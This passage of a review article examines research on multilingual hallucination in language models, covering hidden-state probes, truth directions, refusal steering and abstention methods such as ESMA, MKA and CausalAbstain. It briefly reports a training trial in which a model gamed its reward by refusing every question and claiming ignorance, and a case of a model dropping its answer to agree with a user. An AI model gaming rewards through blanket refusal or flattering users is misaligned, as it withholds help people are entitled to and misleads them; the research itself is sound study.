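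Other models behave differently. On questions from PopQA, a dataset with many obscure entities, Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%. Kazei suggests that whether a model refuses by default depends on how developers train it after its initial training, and lists Llama, Gemma and Claude among the models that do. But Gemma 2 2B hardly ever refused on PopQA or the trivia dataset TriviaQA, so Gemma fits poorly in that group.

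Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal at the last token of the prompt. With a push slightly shorter than the hidden state, 97% of the previously wrong answers now opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended up as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Starting the reply with the opening words of a refusal, instead of steering, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control little beyond how the reply starts. A strong push the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct.

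In Gemma 2 2B, steering with vectors shorter than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. This supports, at more realistic steering strengths, the earlier finding that a linear direction affects refusal in Gemma.

The study has a single author, uses only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and tests steering on 30 questions per group. Many of its reference answers are unverified, and an automated check flagged 22 of the 400 questions about later events as having a wrong answer or a false premise. But a wrong reference answer doesn't change whether a response counts as a refusal, so the refusal counts are more reliable than the accuracy figures.

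### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* examines false answers about subjects that a model recognises. Hou Pong Chan of DAMO Academy co-authored both this sceptical paper and the more optimistic eight-language study by Xiao and colleagues.

The paper's main example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The paper contrasts this with "Barack Obama studied in the city of", for which it counts "Chicago" as correct. But Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. The prompt "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" would make the intended contrast, because the same association would then produce a true sentence. A model has no such association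 for the little-known Brenda Johnston, and might give "Portland" as her birthplace because it is a plausible city.

The team had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 English sentences based on facts in Wikidata, a public database. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the subject's name:

1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token, P.
2. Block attention to the name's tokens, so that the later tokens can't draw on them, and record the new probabilities, Q.
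3. Measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, defined below.
4. Call the error an associated hallucination if the change is larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

The divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M). It is zero when blocking the name changes nothing. Suppose we count all tokens other than "Chicago" as one alternative. If the probability of "Chicago" falls from 90% to 20%, the divergence is 0.28 with natural logarithms. If it falls from 30% to 25%, the divergence is only 0.002.

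| Model | Correct | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

About 16% of Llama's errors were associated. The share rose with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular of three groups, 1% of completions were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. In the most popular group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so unassociated errors were still more than twice as common.

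"Unassociated" is a relative term because the threshold is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must also fall below it, and an unassociated error may still depend on the name, but less than the average correct answer does.

### How well detectors find each kind

For each kind of error, the team trained detectors on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing new errors of the same kind from correct answers. The first three detectors are probes on the model's internal states, and the last two each use a single number.

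| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

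The subject's page views detect Llama's unassociated errors with a score of 0.87, without any access to the model. The best probe scores 0.93, so most of its success could come from the subject's popularity. Page views are useless for detecting associated errors, but the last-token probe still scores 0.69. The hidden state therefore carries some information about correctness apart from whether the model recognizes the subject, though too little for a reliable detector.

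The sorting method explains part of the contrast. Blocking a name can change the output a lot only if the model had put high probability on answers that depend on that name. Errors labelled "associated" therefore tend to be confident, and the answer's probability can't distinguish them from confident correct answers. The paper acknowledges that its attention results partly follow from the labels. It offers as independent evidence a separate experiment in which corrupting the name's hidden states changed associated errors and correct answers to a similar degree. But that experiment also measures how much the output depends on the name, so it is only partly independent.

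The team also fine-tuned Llama to refuse. They paired 1,000 errors of one kind with refusals and included 1,000 correct answers unchanged.

| Errors used for training | Refused unassociated errors | Refused associated errors | Refused questions it had answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | Not stated in the text |

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused questions that had produced associated errors no more often than questions it had answered correctly. It had learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on such questions only from 28% to 33%.

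These experiments cover short English completions and two models of similar size. They do not show whether a larger model, or one that reasons before answering, separates the two kinds of error better.

### Predicting errors from another model's hidden states

Models learn from similar text, so they tend to be familiar with similar subjects. If a probe relies on this familiarity, another model's hidden states should predict a model's errors almost as well as its own hidden states do, as Ji and colleagues found for Llama-2 and Mistral. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. The probes used the hidden state at a question's last token to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly.

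On the full factual tests, probes on another model's states predicted Qwen's and Llama's errors as well as probes on their own states did. Gemma's own states predicted its errors slightly better than other models' states did, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors.

Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on Llama's states can predict most of Qwen's successes just by predicting Llama's. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own states then did better than probes on the other model's states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage appeared at about layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which fits the recall of facts. There was no such advantage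 on maths problems.

The advantage on factual questions is real but very small. In a version of the test that added Qwen3-32B as a source, own-state probes for the three smaller models had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers and inferred from the published differences. At the best layers, the range was about 0.53 to 0.59. On the full factual tests, the layer averages were about 0.74 to 0.80.

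The restricted test also favours probes on a model's own states. If a probe on Llama's states detects whether Llama will succeed, that information gives the wrong prediction for the other model on every question where the two models' results differ. Part of the gap therefore comes from the outside probe doing worse. The gap still implies that models carry private information about their own success, but this information helps the own-state probe less than the gap suggests.

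In another test, the researchers reduced each question to its names and other nouns. The probes kept much of their performance on factual questions, as we would expect if they rely on whether the subject is familiar.

Kazei compared probes with classifiers that use only the question's text. On PopQA, probes on Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states were 24.9 points more accurate than the best text classifier. The gain was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei suggests that this training strengthened the signal, but no experiment isolates that cause. Results from one model family may not hold for another, and much of the detailed evidence on premise probes comes from Qwen models.

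### Transfer between datasets

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Confidence Manifold* whether a model that writes "the capital of Australia is Sydney" internally represents that this is wrong. They trained probes on 11 models while the models processed supplied right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA. The probes' AUROC on new TruthfulQA questions was between 0.80 and 0.97. A direction that represents truth in general should also work on other datasets.

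They then applied probes from eight of the models to science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The average AUROC on these fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. The table gives results for six of the eight models. The last column shows results for probes trained on several datasets, always excluding the one tested.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, joint training |
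|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they ranked the answers backwards. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the labels were easy to read from the hidden states, but along a different direction from those the TruthfulQA probes had learned.

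Changing the dataset within English reduced performance more here than changing the language did for Kyriakou and colleagues' confidence probe, which lost at most 0.09 on average. Testing a probe on the same questions translated into eight languages can therefore make it look more general than it is. The pattern is not universal, however, since CrossHallu's detectors lost little when moved between two Arabic datasets.

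Joint training restored much of the performance in the five instruction-tuned models. This is good evidence for a shared direction, because the training used no labels from the tested dataset. The GPT-2 models gained little, but they are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the cause is unclear.

### Evidence for more general truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that language models have both general and specific truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had dropped its earlier answer to agree with a user.

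A probe trained on all these cases together worked on all of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists. The transfer between the five kinds of statement is better evidence, because a joint probe can succeed by adding up unrelated directions, one for each kind of data. The discriminant plots of Xiao and colleagues have the same weakness. Cho and colleagues also train a probe jointly, but they avoid this problem by testing it on a dataset left out of training.

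Two probes can also agree more than the angle between them suggests. Ying and colleagues compared probe directions w_A and w_B with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test states. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the result largely restates that probes with similar scores make similar rankings. But it also means that a small ordinary cosine, such as the 0.08 that Cho and colleagues report between TruthfulQA and HaluEval, says little by itself. The backwards rankings are stronger evidence of a mismatch.

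A probe's results also depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked them correctly. The two-dimensional structure that Bürger and colleagues described at layer 12 may therefore be a transitional stage between these two patterns. Truth directions for arithmetic appeared in later layers than those for simple facts.

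Recognition and association alone do not easily explain the success on negated statements. All the names are familiar, and a detector that only measured how strongly Paris is associated with a country would score the false statement "Paris is not in France" above the true statement "Paris is not in Australia". A detector can rank both affirmative and negated statements correctly only if the hidden state combines the association with the word "not".

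This doesn't contradict the findings on associated hallucinations. In the statements about cities, the model has the correct fact and can compare the sentence with it. When a model gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago", its strongest association may itself be wrong. A direction that represents agreement with what the model has learned could then mark the false answer as true, because such agreement coincides with truth only where the model has learned the correct fact.

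A direction that can be read from a model's activations does not necessarily affect its answers. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama along directions specific to one kind of statement, its confidence in correct answers rose relative to wrong ones, but steering along the general direction slightly lowered that relative confidence.

### What follows for other languages

Nearly all of these experiments use English, but we can infer some limits of the multilingual tests from their design. A probe could separate SeaRefuse's invented entities from real ones using only a feature for unfamiliar names, so high accuracy on SeaRefuse doesn't show that the probe can detect false answers about real people. Such a feature would help less on the paired premise questions, because "Google" and "OpenAI" are both familiar, but a probe could still succeed by measuring how strongly the model associates each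 company with ChatGPT.

The mix of errors also affects comparisons between languages. For a fixed detector, the overall AUROC is an average weighted by each kind's share of the errors:

AUROC = s · AUROC_associated + (1 − s) · AUROC_unassociated

where s is the share of associated errors. With the last-token figures for Llama, 0.69 and 0.93, the overall value is 0.89 when s is 16% and 0.81 when s is 50%. These figures come from two separately trained probes, so the calculation is only an illustration. It shows that a detector can score 0.08 lower in one language than in another although it finds each kind of error equally well in both.

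How s varies between languages is unknown. Names that are common in English text may be rare in Khmer text, in which case a larger share of errors in Khmer would be unassociated and easier to detect. This might help explain why Datta and colleagues found that detectors often lost less accuracy than the models did in low-resource languages. To check, researchers would have to repeat the attention-blocking experiment with Khmer questions.

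Relying on recognition could also cause two opposite errors outside English. A model may fail to recognise a name in another script and refuse a question it could have answered. The response to "Michael Joordan" suggests that unusual spellings could cause the same failure. Alternatively, the model may recognise the name but fail to retrieve a fact it learned in another language. The known-name feature would then suppress refusal, and the model would invent an answer. The model could make either error when asked about Kreeda Bharti in Hebrew.

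Ferrando and colleagues used English prompts, and Kazei's questions draw mostly on English-language sources. Neither study tests whether a feature found in English responds to the same name in Arabic or Lao script, or whether steering along it changes refusals in those languages. Researchers could test this with names whose facts a model recalls in one language but not in another. If the known-name feature is active in both languages, it tracks recognition of the name rather than recall of the facts. If its activity falls only in the language where recall fails, it tracks what the model knows in each language more closely than the English experiments alone suggest.

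## Using the signal to reduce false answers outside English

A signal in a model's hidden states helps users only if it changes the answers they get. It would help most in languages where models give the most false answers, so we first need to know whether models give more false answers in languages with less training text.

### How often models fail in each language

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, fine-tuned Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on English questions and answers about Singaporean culture. They then asked 500 questions on the same subject in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and language experts checked the answers. For Gemma, 1% of answers were free of hallucination in Tamil, 9% in Chinese and 16% in Malay. For Llama, the figures were 2%, 4% and 18%. Tamil has the least training text of the three languages, but Chinese did worse than Malay despite having far more text. Zheng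 and colleagues point out that Malay shares more words with English. They still found a wide gap with a larger model and more training data, with 85% of answers free of hallucination in English and 24% in low-resource languages.

These figures overstate how often the models stated something false. An answer passed only if it was both accurate and complete, so incomplete answers counted as hallucinations, and "I don't know" would have too.

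In a comparison across more languages, Xiao and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models the false-premise questions from FreshQA, first without and then with a hint that the premise might be false. The table shows the percentage of questions each model handled correctly, presumably by rejecting the premise.

| Language | 7B, no hint | 7B, hint | 72B, no hint | 72B, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.61 | 41.50 | 58.50 | 72.11 |
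| Chinese | 36.05 | 45.58 | 60.54 | 70.75 |
| Vietnamese | 19.73 | 44.22 | 61.90 | 68.03 |
| Thai | 19.73 | 32.65 | 55.10 | 67.35 |
| Indonesian | 22.45 | 38.10 | 59.18 | 72.79 |
| Malay | 19.05 | 37.41 | 55.78 | 73.47 |
| Khmer | 8.16 | 11.56 | 33.33 | 44.90 |
| Lao | 0.68 | 2.04 | 31.29 | 38.10 |

Without the hint, both models fail far more often in Khmer and Lao than in the other languages. Among the other six, failures do not rise steadily as the amount of training text falls, and the larger model does slightly better in Vietnamese than in English. This suggests a sharp drop in performance for the languages with the least text rather than a gradual one. Some of the failures in Lao may be replies that misread the question or make little sense, which a user could spot more easily than a plausible invented date.

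### What the hint experiment shows

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 147 questions. If so, the hint raised the 7B model's correct replies from 29 to 65 in Vietnamese, but only from one to three in Lao. The Lao gain could easily be chance, but the Vietnamese gain is too large for that. The 72B model gained between 6 and 18 points in every language, including 7 in Lao and 12 in Khmer. Model size made more difference than the hint, since the 72B model without the hint beat the 7B model with it in all eight languages.

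Xiao and colleagues conclude that models may underuse what their hidden states contain. But the hint also adds the information that the question is suspect, so even a model with no internal signal might challenge more premises after seeing it. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to add the same hint to questions with true premises. If the model then challenged those just as often, the hint would only have made it more likely to challenge any premise.

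Xiao and colleagues tested only questions with false premises and gave the model the hint on every one, as a perfect detector would have, rather than using a probe to decide which questions got it. A probe that caught 80% of them would raise the 7B model's score in Vietnamese to about 39% instead of 44%, if the questions it caught were typical. Because the test included no questions with true premises, we don't know how many of those the model would wrongly challenge.

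*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea more fully. The benchmark mixes questions that a model should answer with questions that it should not, including some with false premises. A system prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often on questions they should not answer, with no significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). But inappropriate abstentions can increase even when precision is stable. If appropriate abstentions rise from 40 to 60 and inappropriate ones from 10 to 15, precision stays at 80%, but 50% more answerable questions go unanswered. This would matter more in ordinary use, where most questions are answerable.

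### From a probe to a second answer

Xiao and colleagues propose a system that would add the hint only where a probe calls for it:

1. Train probes in every language in advance, and fit a linear projection for every pair of languages.
2. When a question arrives, detect its language.
3. Take the question's hidden state and project it onto the language whose probe works best for it.
4. Apply that language's probe.
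5. If the probe detects a false premise, generate a new answer with a hint.

For Lao in Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the best choice was the Thai probe at layer 32, which reached 86.64% after projection.

The projection adds almost no computation, because a developer can multiply the matrix by the probe's weights once and store the result. The system also generates a second answer for every question it flags, which takes much more computation.

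Most of the probe's flags could be mistakes if few questions have false premises. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Khmer questions have a false premise and the probe misclassifies 12% of each kind, which would give about the highest accuracy that Xiao and colleagues report for Khmer (88%). The probe would catch 88 false premises but also flag 108 of the 900 good questions, so 55% of its flags would be mistakes.

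Different combinations of these two error rates can produce the published accuracy. On a test where three quarters of the questions have true premises, a probe that wrongly flags 5% of those questions and misses 33% of the false premises also scores 88%. The table shows how the results for 1,000 questions change with the error rates and the share of false premises.

| False premises | Good questions flagged | False premises missed | Caught | Good questions flagged (number) | Flags that are mistakes |
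|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 12% | 44 | 114 | 72% |
| 100 | 12% | 12% | 88 | 108 | 55% |
| 250 | 12% | 12% | 220 | 90 | 29% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 67 | 45 | 40% |
| 100 | 28% | 28% | 72 | 252 | 78% |

The third row has the same mix as FreshQA and looks much better than the others. The last row uses about 72% accuracy, the best that probes reached on the harder set of paired questions.

Catching a false premise doesn't guarantee a better answer. In Khmer, the hint improved the 7B model's results by 3.4 points, so the 88 questions caught would yield about three more correct answers. But 108 questions with true premises would get a misleading hint, and if that turned more than three correct answers into wrong ones, the system would do more harm than good. The limit rises to about 10 with the 72B model's gain in Khmer, and to about 22 with the 7B model's gain in Vietnamese. These figures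 are only an illustration because they combine probes and hints from different models. Still, they show that whether the system is worth using could depend on how the hint affects questions with true premises, which has not been tested.

A developer could set a stricter threshold, so that the probe flags fewer good questions but misses more bad ones. Having the system look up flagged questions, instead of hinting that they are wrong, might also help, because a mistaken flag would then add delay without reducing accuracy.

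Xiao and colleagues haven't tested the probe and the hint together. Their abstract describes the transfer methods as "helping reduce hallucination risk in low-resource languages", but the evidence comes from probe accuracies and a separate hint experiment, and neither measures how many false answers the combination would prevent. The probe is also designed to detect only false premises, not missing facts.

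### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues also tried to strengthen the signal itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to translate questions, for example from Khmer to English. GPT-4o had translated these questions from the English training part of SeaRefuse, and linguists had checked the translations. The fine-tuning data contained no answers and no labels showing which questions were answerable. The team then trained and tested new probes on the fine-tuned models.

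For Qwen2.5-7B, training on Khmer–English pairs raised average accuracy at telling true premises from false ones by 2.3 points at the best layer, to 88%. With about 120 test questions per run, that is roughly three more correct classifications in each language. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Accuracy across languages normally drops in those layers, so the training seems to have made the model's internal states more alike across languages. This is more useful for a detector that has to read the upper layers than for one that can use the middle layers, where probes already transfer well.

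On SeaRefuse, the same Khmer–English training changed Qwen2.5-7B's results very little outside Chinese.

| Test language | Before | After | Change in points | Approximate change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.25% | 97.67% | +0.42 | +5 of 1,200 |
| Indonesian | 95.83% | 95.92% | +0.09 | +1 of 1,200 |
| Thai | 93.25% | 93.33% | +0.08 | +1 of 1,200 |
| Vietnamese | 95.45% | 95.20% | −0.25 | −3 of 1,166 |
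| Chinese | 93.58% | 95.92% | +2.34 | +28 of 1,200 |

Chinese gained the most, although the training data contained no Chinese, and it also improved on the premise questions. Xiao and colleagues suggest a "self-defense" mechanism, in which unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards tied to the model's strongest languages. For Qwen, those are probably English and Chinese.

There is little evidence for this. No experiment has identified a safeguard or shown that the unanswerable questions caused the gain. Any fine-tuning on translation might change how the model represents Chinese, perhaps by bringing it closer to English. Training one copy of the model on pairs of answerable questions and another on pairs of unanswerable ones would test the idea. If both copies improved equally in Chinese, a safeguard triggered by unanswerable questions could not be the reason. Repeating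 this with Llama, whose strongest language is English, would show whether the effect depends on which language is the model's strongest or is specific to Qwen.

All these results concern probes. Xiao and colleagues don't report whether the fine-tuned models themselves reject more false premises, or whether they answer ordinary questions as well as they did before being trained only to translate.

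### Training a model to report what it knows

Another approach is to train the model to report its own limits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* introduces ESMA, a method that prompts the model twice for each question, once for the answer and once for whether it knows the answer. The reward depends on both replies.

| Answer to the question | Model claims to know | Model claims not to know |
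|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

If only honest reports were rewarded, a model could earn the reward by refusing every question and claiming to know nothing, as happened in one trial. The table prevents this by also rewarding correct answers.

Because the two replies come from separate runs of the model, ESMA doesn't use ordinary gradient training. It makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and scores them. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well, and repeats. All the training questions were in English.

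The main measure is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claims to know, F is the share of wrongly answered questions that it claims to know, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If the two shares are equal, d′ is 0. If H is 84% and F is 50%, it is about 1.

The table shows d′ and accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on short factual questions in three other languages.

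| Model and language | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 | 6.78% | 5.89% |
| 1.5B, Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 | 2.83% | 1.97% |
| 1.5B, Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 | 9.99% | 8.23% |
| 3B, Chinese | 0.50 | 0.56 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 3B, Korean | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.77% | 3.90% |
| 3B, Spanish | 0.44 | 0.72 | 4.83% | 10.52% |

The score rose in all six cases, so some of what the models learned in English carried over. But the average gain was only 0.17 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger one, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 on three English question sets that were also absent from training. The change of dataset therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The smaller model also became less accurate in all three languages.

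d′ measures how well the model's reports separate right answers from wrong ones, not how often it claims to know, so it can rise without reducing false claims of knowledge. The published figures imply that in Chinese, the share of wrongly answered questions that the 1.5B model claimed to know rose from about 93% before training to about 97% afterwards. In Spanish, it fell from about 84% to 65%. As with probes, the ability to rank answers by how likely they are to be right can carry over from training in English, while the threshold for claiming to know is still wrong for the other language. A few labelled questions in Chinese might be enough to correct the threshold there.

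### Comparing answers across languages

The next two methods leave the model unchanged and use only the text it produces. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) assumes that a model is more likely to be right if it gives the same answer in several languages. The system translates a multiple-choice question into six other languages, gets the model's answer in each, and translates the answers back. It then selects the answer most similar to the rest, computes a confidence score from how closely the others match it, and abstains if the score is below a set threshold.

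Duwal tested five models on 200 questions in each of six languages. The table compares the best accuracy any model reached without the system to the best score any model reached with it.

| Language | Without MKA | With MKA | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 41.95% | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.81% | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.24% | +20.1% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.62% | +15.5% |
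| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.51% | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.41% | −24.6% |

The two columns measure different things. Without MKA, the score is plain accuracy. With it, the score is

(correct answers + abstentions on wrong answers) / all questions × share of questions answered

This formula can reward a model for abstaining at random. If a model with accuracy p does so on a share a of the questions, its score is (1 − a)(p + a(1 − 2p)). For small a, this exceeds p when p is below one third. A model with an accuracy of 15.5% could raise its score to about 26% by abstaining at random on 39% of the questions.

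The 71.2% improvement in Bengali compares 24.5% for Qwen2.5-7B with 41.95% for Gemma 2 27B, which scored 15.5% without the system. Random abstention could explain part of Gemma's gain but not all of it. The 15.5% is also suspicious, because guessing among four options should give 25%. The evaluation scored each reply by how similar its sentence vector was to that of the correct option, so it may have marked right answers with unusual wording as wrong. Duwal also chose each model's confidence cutoff using its results on the same questions. MKA may well help in Bengali, but the 71.2% doesn't measure how many false answers it prevents.

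Duwal attributes the loss in Yoruba partly to poor translation. This limits the method where it would be most useful, because languages with little text for training the model usually also have little for training the translation system.

In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) have the model review its own answer. The model writes feedback three times in the language of the question, or three times in each of several related languages. After reading each piece, it judges whether the answer is true. It also makes three judgements without feedback. The system abstains if the final vote is "false".

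Sun and colleagues add a rule to decide when the feedback should count. Let D be the distribution of judgements without feedback, D_F the distribution with feedback and D₀ a coin toss. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure distance, the rule uses the feedback if

JSD(D_F, D) > JSD(D, D₀)

The feedback can change the outcome only if it shifts the judgements by more than they already differ from chance.

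As published, this rule always gives the same verdict as the majority vote with feedback. Suppose most judgements without feedback (D) are "true" and most with feedback (D_F) are "false". Then D and D_F lie on opposite sides of the coin toss, so D_F is further from D than the coin toss is, and the rule uses the feedback. If the two majorities agree, either vote gives the same verdict. With several languages, the result is always the pooled feedback vote. If the feedback in any language disagrees with the original judgement, the system pools all the feedback votes. If none disagrees, the pooled vote would give the same verdict as the original judgement.

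Any benefit must come from repeated feedback and voting instead. On a multilingual version of MMLU in eight languages, GPT-4o chose correctly between answering and abstaining 73.8% of the time with feedback in several languages, compared with 72.5% for an earlier feedback method without the rule. Results ranged from 83.0% in Italian to 66.0% in Telugu. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the figures were 75.4% and 73.0%. For ChatGPT, feedback in several languages did slightly better than the best alternative on the first test (56.7% against 55.3%) and slightly worse on the second (58.3% against 59.5%).

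This measure also has to be compared with the model's accuracy. A model that never abstains makes the right choice whenever its answer is right, so a model with 74% accuracy would score 74% without any method for abstaining.

### Bringing in knowledge from English

Zheng and colleagues designed CCL-XCoT to improve the answer instead of withholding it. The first of its two training stages brings the hidden states of a text and its translation closer together, first for sentences and then for paragraphs, while the model continues to learn to predict text. The loss for this alignment falls when a sentence is more similar to its own translation than to other sentences in the batch. In the second stage, the model learns to work through a question in English, answer it in English, and then give the answer in the language of the question.

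The table gives the percentage of answers free of hallucination in the Singapore test.

| Training | Gemma, Chinese | Gemma, Malay | Gemma, Tamil | Llama, Chinese | Llama, Malay | Llama, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions and answers | 9 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| With reasoning in English | 48 | 55 | 38 | 50 | 41 | 43 |
| With sentence alignment as well | 68 | 62 | 55 | 69 | 59 | 51 |
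| With paragraph alignment as well | 71 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 63 | 55 |

Most of the improvement comes from reasoning in English, though aligning sentences also helps considerably. The large gains show that the models had learned many of the facts in English but couldn't use them when asked in Tamil. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt helped less in Tamil, reaching 30% for Gemma and 31% for Llama.

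This test favours the method because the researchers put the knowledge into English themselves. Tamil speakers also ask about things the model knows best in Tamil, or not at all, and reasoning in English may not help with those. Even in this test, 40% of Gemma's Tamil answers were still wrong or incomplete, and the method gives the user no way to identify them.

Reasoning could even make a model less likely to abstain when it doesn't have the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the definite answers that followed. Zheng and colleagues don't measure abstention, so it is unclear whether shorter reasoning in English has the same effect.

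### Steering towards another language's answers

Manev told Gemma 3 12B in English to take another nationality's perspective. He also tried to steer its English answers towards those it gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He built each steering vector from pairs of answers, one preferred in English and one preferred in the other language, and searched 48 layers and 15 strengths for the best setting.

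In the version of the test with the clearest results, steering reduced the distance between the English and Bulgarian answer distributions from 0.583 to 0.504, while the perspective instruction alone reduced it to 0.490. For German, steering reduced the distance from 0.524 to 0.436, and the instruction reduced it to 0.396.

Steering also affected answers that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened results for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for 36, while the Spanish vector worsened results for 234 and improved them for 58. The instruction had far smaller side effects.

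These experiments measured agreement with another language's answers, which may be wrong. They also moved English answers towards those in other languages, but a Lao speaker would usually need Lao answers moved towards the English ones. Manev did not steer along a direction for missing knowledge or test whether the model abstained. His results mainly show that a vector that works on chosen examples can do damage elsewhere, and anyone trying to steer refusals in Lao would have to check for this.

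### When to find an answer and when to abstain

The right remedy depends on whether the model has learned the fact in any language. If it has stored the year Kreeda Bharti was founded but can give it only in Hindi, abstaining in Hebrew prevents a false answer but leaves the stored fact unused. If it never learned the year, reasoning in another language can only produce another guess. The table sorts the methods by what they do and by the access they need.

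| Method | What it does about a gap | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a hint | Warns the model, which may then reject the premise | Hidden states |
| Translation fine-tuning | Makes gaps easier for a probe to detect | Weights and hidden states |
| ESMA | Trains the model to report gaps | Weights |
| MKA | Uses knowledge from other languages, and abstains if answers disagree | Text only |
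| CausalAbstain | Withholds answers that the model judges false | Text only |
| CCL-XCoT | Uses knowledge learned in English | Weights |
| Steering for consistency | Shifts the choice among answers the model can already give | Hidden states |

Only MKA both tries the question in other languages and abstains, but it cannot distinguish a missing fact from a failed translation. A probe trained on the model's own errors in each language could help decide which to do. If the probe predicted a wrong answer in Hebrew, the system could try the question in other languages, and abstain if the probe still predicted errors there. None of these studies tests that combination, and its success would depend on whether the probe responds to the missing fact rather than to an unfamiliar name.

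Such a system also needs access to hidden states. Researchers have this access for open models such as Qwen and Llama, but if a service returns only text, only the company running the model could add a probe. Outside developers have to rely on methods such as MKA and CausalAbstain, which take more computation per question. With three feedback languages, CausalAbstain needs the original answer, nine pieces of feedback and twelve judgements, or 22 outputs from the model, while a probe needs one weighted sum over a hidden state that the model has already computed.
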